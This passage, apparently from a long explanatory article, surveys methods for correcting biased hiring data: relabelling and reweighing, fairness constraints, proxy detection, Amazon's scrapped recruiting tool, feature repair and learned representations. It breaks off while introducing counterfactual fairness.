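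### What the original experiments measured

Kamiran and Calders tested their methods on the Census Income data, which describe 48,842 people in the United States and record whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. The share who did was 19.45 percentage points higher among men than among women. A model that predicts from the seven most similar people in the data reproduced most of this gap, at 17.93 points. Preferential sampling, a method related to reweighing, duplicates some borderline records and drops others, so it can be used with training procedures that cannot handle weights. It reduced the gap to 0.11 points. With a decision tree, which predicts from a series of questions about the features, the gap fell from 16.48 to 3.32 points and accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%, compared with 76.3% for predicting a low income for everyone.

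They repeated the tests on 60,420 records from the 2001 Dutch census, predicting who had a prestigious occupation, and on 1,994 American communities, predicting which had a lot of violent crime. Gaps that started at around 40 points shrank considerably, with only a small loss of accuracy. Relabelling and preferential sampling generally gave a better combination of accuracy and parity than plain reweighing.

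These results show that the methods can close a gap with little loss of accuracy, but they provide little evidence about correcting tainted labels, because income is a fact rather than someone's judgment. A woman whose record shows less than $50,000 presumably did earn less than that, even if her employer underpaid her, so changing her label makes the record false. The accuracy figures also compare predictions with the recorded labels, since there are no others. Kamiran and Calders admit that insisting on accuracy is debatable if a biased process produced the labels. They kept it as their measure because any other would require assumptions about which people had been mislabelled, and would favour whichever method shared those assumptions.

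They also prove that if a model predicts the recorded labels perfectly, removing the gap between the two groups while keeping the number of favourable predictions fixed must lower its accuracy by twice the product of the groups' shares of the data, times the gap. For the managers example that is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.20, or 10 percentage points, which leaves accuracy at 90%. The model that picks exactly the qualified applicants also scores 90% on the recorded labels, so a developer could not use accuracy to distinguish it from one that hires 300 of each sex.

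### Stating how the bias works

Later methods start from an explicit assumption about how fair labels became the recorded ones. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019), by Heinrich Jiang and Ofir Nachum of Google, assumes that the biased labels are as close to the fair ones as they could be while still producing a gap of a given size between groups. It measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the fair labels would have favoured each group at the same rate, this assumption implies that prejudice multiplied the odds of a favourable label (the probability divided by one minus the probability) by the same factor for everyone in the disadvantaged group. The developer can undo this by giving favourable labels in that group more weight than unfavourable ones.

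The right factor is unknown at the start, so the algorithm searches for it. It trains a model with equal weights and compares the group's predicted hiring rate with the overall rate. If the group's rate is too low, it gives slightly more weight to the group's favourable labels and trains again, repeating this until the rates match. Jiang and Nachum prove that training with the right weights is equivalent to training on the fair labels, apart from a change in how often each kind of applicant appears.

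The proof holds if prejudice worked that way. The company hired 60% of women with strong résumés, 30% of those with average ones and 6% of those with weak ones, which comes to 32% of women overall if the three groups were equal in size. If it hired 40% of men, the method multiplies the women's odds by about 1.6, which gives fair rates of roughly 70%, 40% and 9%. But if managers had turned away a fifth of the qualified women at every level, the fair rates would be 75%, 37.5% and 7.5%. Both sets average 40%, and the differences between them are modest. The assumption that women's fair rate was 40% overall matters far more, and it comes from the developer, not the hiring data.

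Jiang and Nachum tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose true labels are known. They picked a fifth of the training images at random and labelled them all "2".

| Training method | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|
| True labels | 97.85% |
| Corrupted labels, no correction | 88.18% |
| Adjusting the trained model's outputs | 89.79% |
| Adding a fairness constraint to training | 94.05% |
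| Jiang and Nachum's weights | 96.16% |

The weights recovered most of the lost accuracy. However, the experimenters set the target share of 2s at 10%, the rate in the true labels. An employer would need the equivalent figure, the share of women whom a fair process would have hired. On five ordinary benchmarks without true labels, the method usually closed the gaps well, but sometimes with much higher measured error. For the data on crime in American communities, equalising the groups' rates raised the error from 11.62% to 30.06%. Nobody can say how much of that increase was real error and how much was disagreement with bad labels.

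A developer can also write the suspected prejudice into the training procedure. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) does this with a programming language for probabilistic rules. In the managers example, the rule would be that a qualified woman is recorded as "hired" unless prejudice intervened, which happens with probability *b*. The model predicts whether she is qualified, the rule converts that into a prediction of the recorded label, and training compares the second prediction with the file. If the developer sets *b* to one half, the model fits the file best by predicting that all 400 women with good résumés were qualified. If *b* is zero, it fits best by predicting that only half of them were. When the company uses the model, it drops the rule and keeps the prediction of whether the applicant is qualified.

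This approach gives the right answer, including the right order of applicants, if the developer supplies the right *b*. Adriaensen and colleagues say *b* can come from knowledge of the field or from a small set of people who have both a biased and an unbiased label, such as past applicants who also did a blind-graded work sample. They rule out learning *b* along with the model, because more than one model then fits the data best, and some of those models are biased. Their method improved both fairness and accuracy on the unbiased labels in tests on artificial data with known biases, with the right kind of bias written into the rules.

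### When a fairness constraint recovers the right model

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, found conditions under which a developer does not need *b*. They train the model under the equal-opportunity constraint, the one Kallus and Zhou studied. Because the developer has only the recorded labels, the model must select the same share of the people marked "hired" in each group. Under Blum and Stangl's conditions, the model that makes the fewest errors on the biased records while meeting this constraint is also the most accurate model on the true labels.

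Suppose the managers had rejected 240 of the 400 qualified women. A model that can tell the sexes apart would then make 160 errors on the recorded labels by rejecting all 400 women and 240 by selecting them all, so ordinary training leads to a model that hires no women. Under the constraint, a model that selects none of the women marked "hired" must also select none of the men marked "hired", which adds 400 errors to the 160. Selecting every qualified person of either sex still produces only 240 errors, so the men's reliable labels push the model towards treating the women correctly.

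The theorem assumes the following:

- The best possible model selects the same share of each group and has the same error rate, η, in each, with the errors spread evenly over all kinds of applicants.
- Prejudice turned each true "hired" label in the disadvantaged group into "rejected" with the same probability, ν, whatever the person's features.
- The disadvantaged group's share of the population, *r*, is not too large for the amount of noise. If nobody is missing from the file, the requirement reduces to 2rν(1 − η) < 1 − 2η.

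In the original managers example, *r* and ν are both one half and η is zero, so the last condition holds, since 0.5 < 1. If even the best model were wrong about more than a third of people, the condition would fail, and the constrained model with the fewest errors would hire nobody. The full theorem also allows for qualified or unqualified members of the group to be missing from the data at random. Blum and Stangl calculate that if the group is no more than a third of the population and η is below one quarter, the best model can be recovered however many labels prejudice changed, short of all of them. The proof assumes unlimited data.

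Similar-sounding constraints do worse. Equalised odds also requires equal selection rates among people marked "rejected". This rules out the right model, which selects the qualified women whom the managers turned down, because the managers turned down no qualified men. Requiring equal selection rates overall fails when people are missing from the file. If 200 of the qualified women had never applied, the right model would select 40% of the men in the file and 25% of the women, which this constraint forbids.

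Blum and Stangl also studied a form of reweighing, which gives women's favourable labels enough weight to make the women's hiring rate equal the men's. In the managers example the weight is about 2.67 and the women's rate becomes 40%, which is correct in this case. Reweighing works when the labels are the only problem but can fail when people are missing as well. Suppose the company's reputation had put off most of the weaker female candidates, so that only 100 unqualified women applied along with the 400 qualified ones. The managers would have hired 200 of the 500 women, or 40%, the same rate as for men. With no gap to correct, relabelling would change nothing and reweighing would give every record a weight of 1, even though half of the qualified women had been rejected because of prejudice. The equal-opportunity constraint would still lead to the right model.

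Real prejudice seems most likely to break the second assumption. Suppose that half of the qualified women had taken a career break, and that the managers rejected exactly those 200. A model can now learn the prejudice from the résumés. If it selects the 400 qualified men and the 200 qualified women without a break, it agrees with every label and selects 100% of the recorded hires of each sex. It therefore meets the constraint, even though it rejects every qualified woman who had taken a break. A model that selects all the qualified men and women also meets the constraint, but it contradicts 200 labels, so training is more likely to produce the prejudiced model.

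A weaker pattern can cause the same failure. Suppose the managers rejected 80% of qualified women with a break and 20% of those without. A model that selects every qualified person contradicts 200 labels. A model that selects all the qualified men but only the qualified women without a break contradicts 80 labels and selects 80% of the women marked "hired". To select the same share of men marked "hired", it has to reject 80 of the 400 qualified men, which raises the total to 160 errors. The constrained model with the fewest errors would therefore hire 320 men and 200 women.

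In both examples, the right model satisfies the constraint but no longer makes the fewest errors on the biased records. Blum and Stangl assume that prejudice affects qualified people at random, which spreads the wrong labels evenly among them. Rejecting some qualified applicants then reduces errors only if selecting nobody would reduce them further, which the third condition rules out. But when the wrong labels cluster among women with a career break, a model can reduce its errors by rejecting just those women and few or no men. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) extends the theorem to error rates that vary from person to person, but the proof depends on the fact that the bias it covers lowers women's probabilities of being hired without changing their order. If fair hiring rates of 100%, 50% and 10% for strong, average and weak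 résumés become 60%, 30% and 6%, a lower cut-off for women can correct for the bias. If prejudice against career breaks instead gives a woman with a strong résumé and a break a 20% chance, and one with an average résumé and no break a 40% chance, no single cut-off for women can put the two back in the right order.

This also explains why Kallus and Zhou reached a more pessimistic conclusion about the same constraint. In their model, women needed higher scores than men to enter the data, so whether a woman was missing depended on her features. Any manager's prejudice would probably depend on something in the application, such as a gap in employment, a foreign degree or a part-time job.

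### Tests against known true labels

Testing whether a correction brings a model closer to the truth requires a data set with two sets of labels, one biased and one unbiased. *ABCFair* (2024) compares several fairness methods on school-performance data of this kind. Among models trained and tested on the biased labels, the fairer ones were less accurate, which is the usual trade-off. In tests on the unbiased labels, fairness and accuracy rose together. The methods that had looked best on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so an employer that chose a method by testing it on the company's own records could choose badly.

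Checking the remaining gap on those records is no safer. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes tests on models that outline objects in pictures, with labels corrupted on purpose. When the corruption in a set of celebrity photographs rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between groups measured on the corrupted labels fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, but the true gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%. A developer who had only the corrupted labels would have thought the model was getting fairer.

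Not every test has favoured fairness corrections. The experiments in *Bias-Tolerant Fair Classification* (2021) included two methods that enforce fairness and two that treat bad labels as noise to correct. The fairness methods left smaller gaps between groups but agreed less well with the clean labels, apparently because they had changed predictions for the wrong people. That fits the managers example, where relabelling equalised the groups partly by demoting qualified men. *ABCFair* found the opposite, most likely because equalising the groups brings a model closer to the truth only when the groups are more equal in reality than in the records.

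Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested what happens when the labels are accurate and the groups really do differ. They simulated 3,000 data sets of 10,000 people for each of six combinations of group size and event rate, and applied Kamiran and Calders's weights. The worst results came when one group made up a fifth of the population and had an event rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for everyone else. The share of that group's true cases that the model missed rose by six percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. About three-quarters of the apparent improvement in fairness came from this increase, and the rest came from better treatment of the other group. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the extra missed cases.

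Ionescu and colleagues discuss medical screening, but the arithmetic is the same in hiring. If a small group of applicants is unusually well qualified, perhaps because only its strongest members apply, reweighing will lower its scores. The researchers note that reweighing may help when the labels undercount a group, as they would if doctors had failed to screen its members. The same weights can therefore improve or distort a dataset, depending on whether its labels undercount the group, which the dataset doesn't record.

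Leaving biased labels uncorrected is also risky. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) removed some of a disadvantaged group's records in one set of tests and changed some of its favourable labels to unfavourable in another. The changed labels harmed fairness much more than the missing records did, even when the bias was weak.

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) measured how biased labels harm admissions. They took 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy and treated the admissions officers' scores, most of which were between 10 and 17, as the truth. They then raised the men's scores, lowered the women's, and trained a model on the text of the applications. When the average change was 2.5 points in each direction, the top fifth of the model's ranking contained almost no women, and the true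 quality of the selected class fell as less qualified men replaced more qualified women. Isley and colleagues are sceptical of reweighing and of adjusting for label noise, because both need strong assumptions about how the labels became biased. Their remedy changes the model's inputs rather than the labels.

### The need for group data

Relabelling and reweighing require the developer to know the sex or race of everyone in the training file. Jiang and Nachum's weights, the equal-opportunity constraint and the rules in *ProbLog4Fairness* also require this, since each treats the groups differently during training. Kamiran and Calders preferred not to use sex or race when scoring new applicants, partly because an employer may have to defend those decisions in court. Blum and Stangl let the model use this information, or infer it from other features, because the best rule for one group may differ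 from the best rule for the other. Correcting by race or sex also carries legal risk.

Many employers do not have the data on race, sex or age that these methods require. Applicants can usually decline to state their race or sex, and the dispute over Workday's records shows that a vendor may hold no ages. A developer could guess sex from first names, but wrong guesses would make the gap in hiring rates look smaller. If the guess were wrong for a tenth of the men and a tenth of the women in the managers example, the hiring rates would appear to be 38% and 22%. The apparent gap would be 16 points instead of 20, and relabelling would change 80 pairs instead of 100.

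Correcting for one attribute may also not be enough. Kamiran and Calders point out that black women may be at a disadvantage in a dataset where white women are not. Correcting for sex alone would then promote the women with the highest scores, who would mostly be white.

Some newer methods are meant to work with less group data. *FairNet* (2025) presents a correction for neural networks, with versions for complete, partial and no group data. The last version flags people whose internal representation in the model is unusual and treats them as the group that needs help. In a hiring file, those people might be women in a department of men, but they might also be career changers or applicants with badly formatted résumés.

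## Removing or transforming the features that reveal race or sex

A developer can also leave the labels alone and change the features. The simplest change is to delete the column for race or sex, which would work well if nothing else in the file revealed the attribute. In the managers example, a model with no information about sex would give all 800 qualified applicants, men and women alike, the same score of 0.75. But in most real files, other features do reveal the attribute.

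### Proxies

*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) describes a lending algorithm that doesn't use race but rejects people who attended a particular high school, and attendance there may correlate closely with race. A developer looking for a single strong proxy like this has a fair chance of finding it. Many weak proxies are harder to notice, and together they can reveal just as much about a person's race.

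Suppose a résumé contains independent clues to the applicant's sex, such as hobbies, turns of phrase and old job titles, and a guess based on any one clue is right 60% of the time. A guess based on the majority of 21 clues is right about 83% of the time, and with 101 clues, about 98%. Real clues overlap, so reaching the same accuracy would take more of them, but a model may have thousands. Prince and Schwarcz (2023) expect proxy discrimination to become a more fundamental problem for the law as AI systems improve and data sets grow.

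The developer could delete the proxies too, but many of them also carry legitimate information. An applicant's high school may indicate race and also whether the applicant had a chance to study calculus. If an employer deleted everything that correlates with sex, it might have little left to judge applicants on.

*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, by Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, presents algorithms that search the trained model instead of the data. They look for parts of the model that correlate closely with the protected attribute and influence the model's predictions. Since a part can combine several features, the search can find a group of features that each reveal the attribute only weakly, which someone checking one feature at a time would miss. The developer still has to decide whether a part found this way also measures something the job requires.

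### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon tried to remove proxies by hand. In 2014 it began building software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported the story for Reuters from interviews with five people familiar with the work. A team in Edinburgh created 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The training data were résumés Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

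By 2015 the company had realised that the system's ratings of applicants for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The system marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to skills most applicants shared, such as knowing programming languages, and favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

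Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but Dastin's sources said the models could still sort candidates in some other discriminatory way. Verbs such as "executed" can also reveal sex, but few people would think to list them, and there could be hundreds like them among the 50,000 terms. Deleting "women's" also leaves the other clues on the same résumé.

Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Besides being biased, the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin's account does not establish what caused the penalty. It could have come from prejudiced hiring decisions or from a training method that rewarded resemblance to past candidates, who were mostly male.

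### Averaging the attribute out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed keeping the protected attribute in training, then giving everyone the same average value for it when the model makes predictions. They present this as a way to eliminate proxy effects while losing less accuracy than banning the contentious features would.

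Suppose 100 men and 100 women do equally good work, but their supervisors rate every woman ten points too low, and 20 of the women went to women's colleges. Those 20 women's ratings are ten points too low, while the ratings of the other 80 women and the 100 men are 4.4 points too low on average. If the developer deletes sex from the data, the model therefore takes off about 5.6 points for a women's college. If the developer includes sex, the model takes off ten points for being a woman and nothing for the college. If the developer then gives everyone the average value for sex, every score falls by five points, so nobody's rank depends on sex or on the college.

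Zhu (2024), in *Machine Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, gives a more general formula, a weighted sum of the scores that the same features would earn in each group. With two groups and equal weights it is

score(x) = ½ f(man, x) + ½ f(woman, x),

where *f(man, x)* is the model's prediction for a man with features *x*. In the managers example, a qualified man scores 1 and a qualified woman 0.5, so every qualified applicant ends up with 0.75. Zhu points out that a rule requiring decision makers to be colour-blind would still let them discriminate through proxies, which this formula is meant to prevent. Prince and Schwarcz list a similar requirement among their proposals, under which firms would have to use models that isolate the predictive power of the non-suspect variables.

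Averaging does not remove prejudice that acted through another feature. In the earlier example, the managers rejected exactly the 200 qualified women who had taken a career break. If they hired every qualified man, with or without a break, a qualified person with a break would score (1 + 0)/2, or 0.5, and a qualified person without one would score 1. Qualified men and women with the same break history would get the same score, but if more women than men have taken breaks, more women will rank low.

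Averaging also does not correct distorted features. If a woman's previous employer paid her $54,000 for work that earned a man $60,000, she still scores below him, because the method guarantees equal scores only for people with equal features.

When prejudice has distorted the other features, a model may need to use race or sex to score people. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg and colleagues discuss high school teachers whose racial bias affects the recommendation letters they write. Only a model with access to race can detect that students from one group earn better college grades than their letters suggest, and raise its predictions to match. This correction depends on the grades being fair. If the model were instead trained to predict past admission decisions, and the admissions officers shared the teachers' bias, it could learn to use race to mark the same students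 down again. Using the attribute therefore helps when prejudice affected the features and the labels are sound. If prejudice affected the labels, averaging out the attribute helps instead, but an old hiring file may have both problems.

### Ranking college applicants with and without race

Deleting race can have a large effect if the other features are weak proxies for it. Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024), in *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, studied 59,833 applications to a selective, engineering-focused American university over four admissions cycles. They trained a model on the first three cycles to predict whom the university admitted, then used it to rank the 15,540 applicants in the fourth. The top fifth formed the pool that admissions staff would review first. They then retrained the model without the 12 features describing race and ethnicity.

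| Top fifth of applicants | With race | Without race |
|---|---|---|
| Under-represented minorities | 53% | 20% |
| Low-income applicants | 31% | 26% |
| Applicants the university admitted or waitlisted | 47% | 49% |
| Average test percentile, where submitted | 97.0 | 97.8 |

Under-represented minorities (Black, Latino, Native American and Pacific Islander applicants) made up 16% of applicants in the fourth cycle and 51% of those admitted. The model with race had learned to favour them, as the university had. The model without race kept only a little of this preference, so the remaining features did not reveal race well enough to reproduce it. When the researchers also removed sex, family background and other features that applicants cannot control, the minority share fell to 15%.

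In this case, deletion removed a preference that helped minority applicants. It could also remove a penalty, but a college would have to measure how much of the penalty remained, because that depends on the other features.

Lee and colleagues conclude that removing race made the top pool much less diverse without meaningfully improving its academic merit. The evidence on diversity is stronger than the evidence on merit. The average test percentile rose by roughly the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT, but about a third of recent applicants submitted no scores, and averages this close to the maximum cannot differ much. The other measure of merit, whether the university admitted or waitlisted an applicant, comes from the same admissions office whose decisions the model was trained to reproduce.

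Deleting race also made individual results less stable. The researchers retrained each model 1,000 times on resampled data and called an applicant's result consistent if at least 97.5% of the models agreed on whether to place that person in the top pool. Removing race raised the share of applicants with inconsistent results from 31% to 42%.

### Testing how well the features reveal the group

A developer can test for proxies by trying to predict race or sex from the other features. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, connected the result of this test to the four-fifths rule. They measure it by the balanced error rate, which averages the error rates for the two groups:

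balanced error rate = ½ × (share of men mistaken for women + share of women mistaken for men).

The balanced error rate is 0 for perfect prediction and 0.5 for random guessing. The ordinary error rate would be misleading in a file with 950 men and 50 women, because someone who guessed "man" every time would be wrong only 5% of the time. The balanced error rate averages the error rates for men and women, which here are 0 and 1, so it would be 0.5, the same as for random guessing.

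Let β be the share of women whom a model selects. Feldman and colleagues prove that a data set allows a model to fail the four-fifths rule if and only if someone can predict sex from the features with a balanced error rate of at most

½ − β/8.

The proof uses a crude predictor that guesses "man" for everyone the model selects and "woman" for everyone it rejects. In the managers example, a model that copies the managers selects 40% of the men and 20% of the women. The predictor is therefore wrong about 60% of the men and 20% of the women, so its balanced error rate is (0.60 + 0.20)/2 = 0.40. With β at 0.20, the threshold is 0.5 − 0.025 = 0.475. Since 0.40 is below 0.475, the features reveal enough about sex for a model to fail the rule, as this one does.

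The threshold comes from the case where the selection ratio is exactly 0.80. If the model selects 20% of women, it must select 25% of men, and the crude predictor's error is (0.75 + 0.20)/2 = 0.475. A wider gap between the sexes makes the error smaller. So if even the best possible predictor of sex has an error above 0.475, no model that selects at least 20% of women can fail the four-fifths rule. Conversely, someone who can predict sex from the features can build a discriminatory model by selecting everyone predicted to be a man.

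An employer can run this test before training a hiring model. Feldman and colleagues tried it on three data sets, each in its original form and in 20 altered versions. When the error was above the threshold, none of the three types of model they trained produced a ratio much below 0.80.

However, the guarantee depends on β, the share of women selected. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) points out that a high balanced error rate does not by itself rule out disparate impact. If a model selects 4% of the men and none of the women, the crude predictor misclassifies 96% of the men and none of the women, so its balanced error rate is (0.96 + 0)/2, or 0.48. That is above 0.475, but the selection ratio is zero. An employer that assumes it will select 20% of women when it tests its file, and then selects far fewer, loses the guarantee. The test also requires the best possible predictor,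 because a better algorithm might predict sex from the features even if another cannot.

### Feature repair

If a file fails the test, Feldman and colleagues propose changing the features until they no longer reveal the group, while keeping the order of people within each group. For a test score, the developer would do the following:

1. Rank the men by score, and rank the women separately.
2. At each rank, find the midpoint between the man's score and the woman's. With more than two groups, use the median.
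3. Replace both scores with that value.

A setting called λ controls how far each score moves toward the midpoint. At λ = 0 no score changes, at λ = 0.5 each score moves halfway, and at λ = 1 each score reaches the midpoint.

| Rank within group | Original (man / woman) | λ = 0.5 (man / woman) | λ = 1 (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 / 82 | 88 / 84 | 86 |
| Second | 80 / 72 | 78 / 74 | 76 |
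| Third | 70 / 58 | 67 / 61 | 64 |
| Fourth | 60 / 48 | 57 / 51 | 54 |

The effect of a partial repair depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 75, two men and one woman pass on both the original and the half-repaired scores, while two of each pass on the fully repaired scores. With a cut-off of 60, all four men and two of the women pass on the original scores, while three of each pass on the half-repaired scores. Half repair also leaves sex identifiable from the scores in this small file, because no man has the same half-repaired score as any woman.

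Feature repair can correct distortions that averaging leaves in place. If employers underpaid every woman by 10%, a man on $60,000 and a woman on $54,000 hold the same rank among their own sex, and repair gives both $57,000. But to repair a new applicant's data, the developer has to know the applicant's sex. In the table, full repair changes a woman's 72 to 76, but a man with 72 would rank between the second and third men, so his score would become about 66. Giving two people different scores for the same test result because of their sex may be disparate treatment.

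Feldman and colleagues repair each feature separately, which can leave combinations of features that reveal sex. Suppose half of the men have both long experience and a high test score, and the other half have neither, while half of the women have only long experience and the other half have only a high score. Each feature is equally common in both sexes, so repair changes nothing. Yet anyone with both or neither must be a man, and a model that can combine the two features can use this. Repeating the prediction test on the repaired file should reveal the problem if the predictor can also combine features.

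### The accuracy lost in the experiments

Feldman and colleagues measured accuracy as one minus the balanced error rate for predicting the label, so 50% is no better than guessing. On the Census Income data, full repair by sex reduced accuracy from about 74% to 72%. On a German data set of 1,000 people with good or bad credit, where the protected attribute was being 25 or younger, accuracy fell from about 72% to 50%. They suspected that the difference came from the credit labels. In both cases, the original data failed the four-fifths rule and the repaired data passed.

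Repairing the census data for race and sex together reduced accuracy about as much as the more damaging of the two repairs did alone. This is encouraging for an employer worried about discrimination against black women in particular, but the researchers attribute the result partly to the size of the data set, which left enough people in each subgroup.

The method works only on features whose values have an order, so the researchers removed all unordered categories before their experiments. In hiring data, this would mean dropping colleges, employers and job titles, which contain much of the information about both sex and ability. AIF360, a free fairness toolkit, includes the method under the name Disparate Impact Remover. That version accepts only protected attributes with two values, according to *BiMi Sheets* (2025).

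Later work looked for partial repairs that would reduce accuracy less. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) compares moving everyone part of the way with fully repairing randomly chosen records and leaving the rest unchanged. For a logistic model, the ratio reached 0.80 when the random method repaired 30% of records, with a prediction error of 20.7%. Moving everyone part of the way required λ = 0.55 to reach the same ratio and gave an error of 21.4%. The random method was better on average, but two women with identical résumés could get different scores because it repaired only one of their records.

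### Learned representations

A developer can also use a computer to learn a new set of features that predict the label without revealing the group. In *Learning Fair Representations* (2013), Zemel and colleagues describe each person by how closely they resemble each of a few typical profiles, called prototypes. They choose prototypes that help predict the label and preserve most of the original information, while keeping the average resemblance to each prototype equal between groups. Unlike feature repair, this method can handle combinations of features, because each prototype is a complete profile.

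Feldman and colleagues compared this method with partial repair on the census and credit data, and found repair more accurate at every level of fairness. But even without repair, their logistic model was much fairer and more accurate than the one Zemel and colleagues had used as a baseline. Some of repair's advantage may therefore have come from model configuration.

Equal group averages do not guarantee that the new features hide which group a person belongs to. Suppose every man has a resemblance of 0.5 to some prototype, while half of the women have 0.9 and half have 0.1. The average is 0.5 for both sexes, but a model can still tell each person's sex from the number.

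Some later methods train an adversary, a second model that predicts the group from the new features, and adjust the features until the adversary fails. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found that an adversary's accuracy could fall to chance level during training even though the features still contained information about the group. When they then trained a new classifier on the same features, it did substantially better than chance. Developers who try to remove race or sex from inside a language model face the same difficulty.

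### Repaired features and tainted labels

Feature repair leaves the labels as the managers recorded them. Feldman and colleagues did this to preserve the ability to predict the outcome, and they acknowledged that the labels might be "faulty". They also noted that losing accuracy may be desirable if that accuracy came from past discrimination.

In the original managers example, the biased labels do little harm after repair. Because the repaired data no longer reveal sex, a model ranks all 800 qualified applicants equally. This works because the managers rejected qualified women without regard to anything else in the file. When prejudiced decisions depended on some other feature, a model can learn that pattern from the repaired data.

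Suppose the file records months away from work. The managers hired all 400 qualified men but only 200 of the 400 qualified women, rejecting those with the longest absences. Women's absences are generally longer, so the developer repairs this feature, using only the qualified applicants to keep the arithmetic simple. Men and women now have the same distribution of values, but the rejected women still have the longest absences among women. The half of the group with longer repaired absences therefore contains 200 men labeled "hired" and 200 women labeled "rejected", so the model scores everyone in that half 0.5. Everyone in the other half is labeled "hired" and scores 1.

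If the company has 400 vacancies, it hires 200 men and 200 women. The ratio of selection rates is 1, so the result passes a four-fifths check. Yet the model still rejects people with the same absences that the managers had held against women, so the repair has spread the effect of the prejudice evenly between the sexes without removing it. The model also rejects 200 qualified men, some of whom may have been away for only a month or two.

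Repair can also erase real differences in qualification. Suppose the scores in the earlier table come from an accurate test and the job requires a score of 70, so three of the men and two of the women are qualified. Full repair lowers the score of the man who had 70 to 64, and he is wrongly rejected. If the job requires 75, full repair raises the score of the woman who had 72 to 76, and she is selected although she is unqualified. If the test had instead understated the women's ability by the full gap at each rank, her true score would be 80 and selecting her would be right, but rejecting the man at the cutoff of 70 would still be a mistake. An employer cannot tell from the scores alone whether the test understated her ability.

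### The assumption that the groups are equal

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), who had helped develop feature repair, distinguish the qualities a decision should depend on from the features that someone has measured. A college might care about an applicant's perseverance, for example, but have only survey results about it. Since nobody can observe the quality itself, any claim to treat people fairly, including one based on feature repair, depends on an assumption about how that quality relates to the measured features.

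Friedler and colleagues consider two assumptions about how the features relate to the underlying qualities. Under "what you see is what you get", the features measure those qualities accurately. Under "we're all equal", the groups have nearly the same distribution of those qualities, so any large difference between their features comes from biased measurement or unequal treatment. Friedler and colleagues prove that a method that equalises the groups' outcomes avoids discrimination if the second assumption is true, however distorted the features are. If the first is true, the same method is unfair to individuals. They regard feature repair and the method of Zemel and colleagues as attempts to reconstruct the unobserved qualities by assuming that the groups are equal.

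This answers the objection about erasing real differences, since on this assumption there are none. But it does not correct the tainted labels. In the example of absences from work, the men and women were equally qualified, and the model still learned the managers' prejudice.

The assumption may also be only partly true. If one group is somewhat better qualified on average and the features exaggerate its lead, equalising the groups disadvantages the better-qualified group, while using the features unchanged disadvantages the other. Friedler and colleagues cite research in which verbal questions on the SAT worked differently for African-American students, which is good reason to doubt that the scores measure ability equally well. A college could use such outside evidence to estimate how much to adjust the scores, but full repair would remove the whole gap, whatever its causes.

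Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups do differ but the decision maker should treat them as if they did not, because the difference comes from circumstances such as poor neighbourhood schools. Adopting this reading is a choice about justice, so data can't refute it. It suits a college that wants to admit people for their potential and can teach them what they missed. It is harder to defend when an employer needs someone with the skill now, because the applicant still lacks the training, whoever is at fault.

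Even if men and women are equally able in general, those who apply for a particular job may not be. In an earlier version of the managers example, the company's reputation put off most of the weaker female candidates, so 400 qualified and 100 unqualified women applied, along with 400 qualified and 600 unqualified men. Suppose a feature is 1 for qualified applicants and 0 for the rest, and the developer breaks ties at random when ranking them. Among the top 40% of each sex, everyone is qualified and keeps a score of 1. In the next 40%, the women are qualified and the men are not, so repair gives all of them 0.5. A model trained on the repaired feature could not distinguish those 200 qualified women from 400 unqualified men.

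## Using causal models to reconstruct fair decisions

Full feature repair treats the whole difference between men's and women's records as distortion. With a causal model, the developer can choose which parts of that difference to correct. The developer writes down how sex affected each entry in an applicant's record, then calculates what the entries would have been if the applicant's sex had been different. Of all the cleaning methods, this is the most direct way to estimate what would have happened without discrimination, but it also needs the most assumptions.

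### A causal graph for a hiring file

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Suppose a company's file records each applicant's sex, field of study and years of experience, along with a manager's mark out of 100. The company hired everyone who got 70 or more. A developer might draw these arrows:

- sex → field, because fewer women than men study engineering;
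- sex → experience, because more women take time out to raise children;
- field → mark and experience → mark, because the manager values engineers and experience;
- sex → mark, because the manager is prejudiced.

The developer then needs an equation for each effect. Let S be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and let F be 1 for an engineer and 0 for anyone else. Suppose the equations that fit the file are

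experience = 6 + 2S + u

mark = 20 + 5 × experience + 10F + 4S + v.

Here *u* and *v* stand for everything else that affects a person's experience or mark. Under these equations, prejudice directly lowers a woman's mark by four points, and having two fewer years of experience lowers it by another ten.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. For someone with features *x* and protected attribute *a*, the chance of each prediction *y* must satisfy

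P(Ŷ = y if A = a | x, a) = P(Ŷ = y if A = a′ | x, a),

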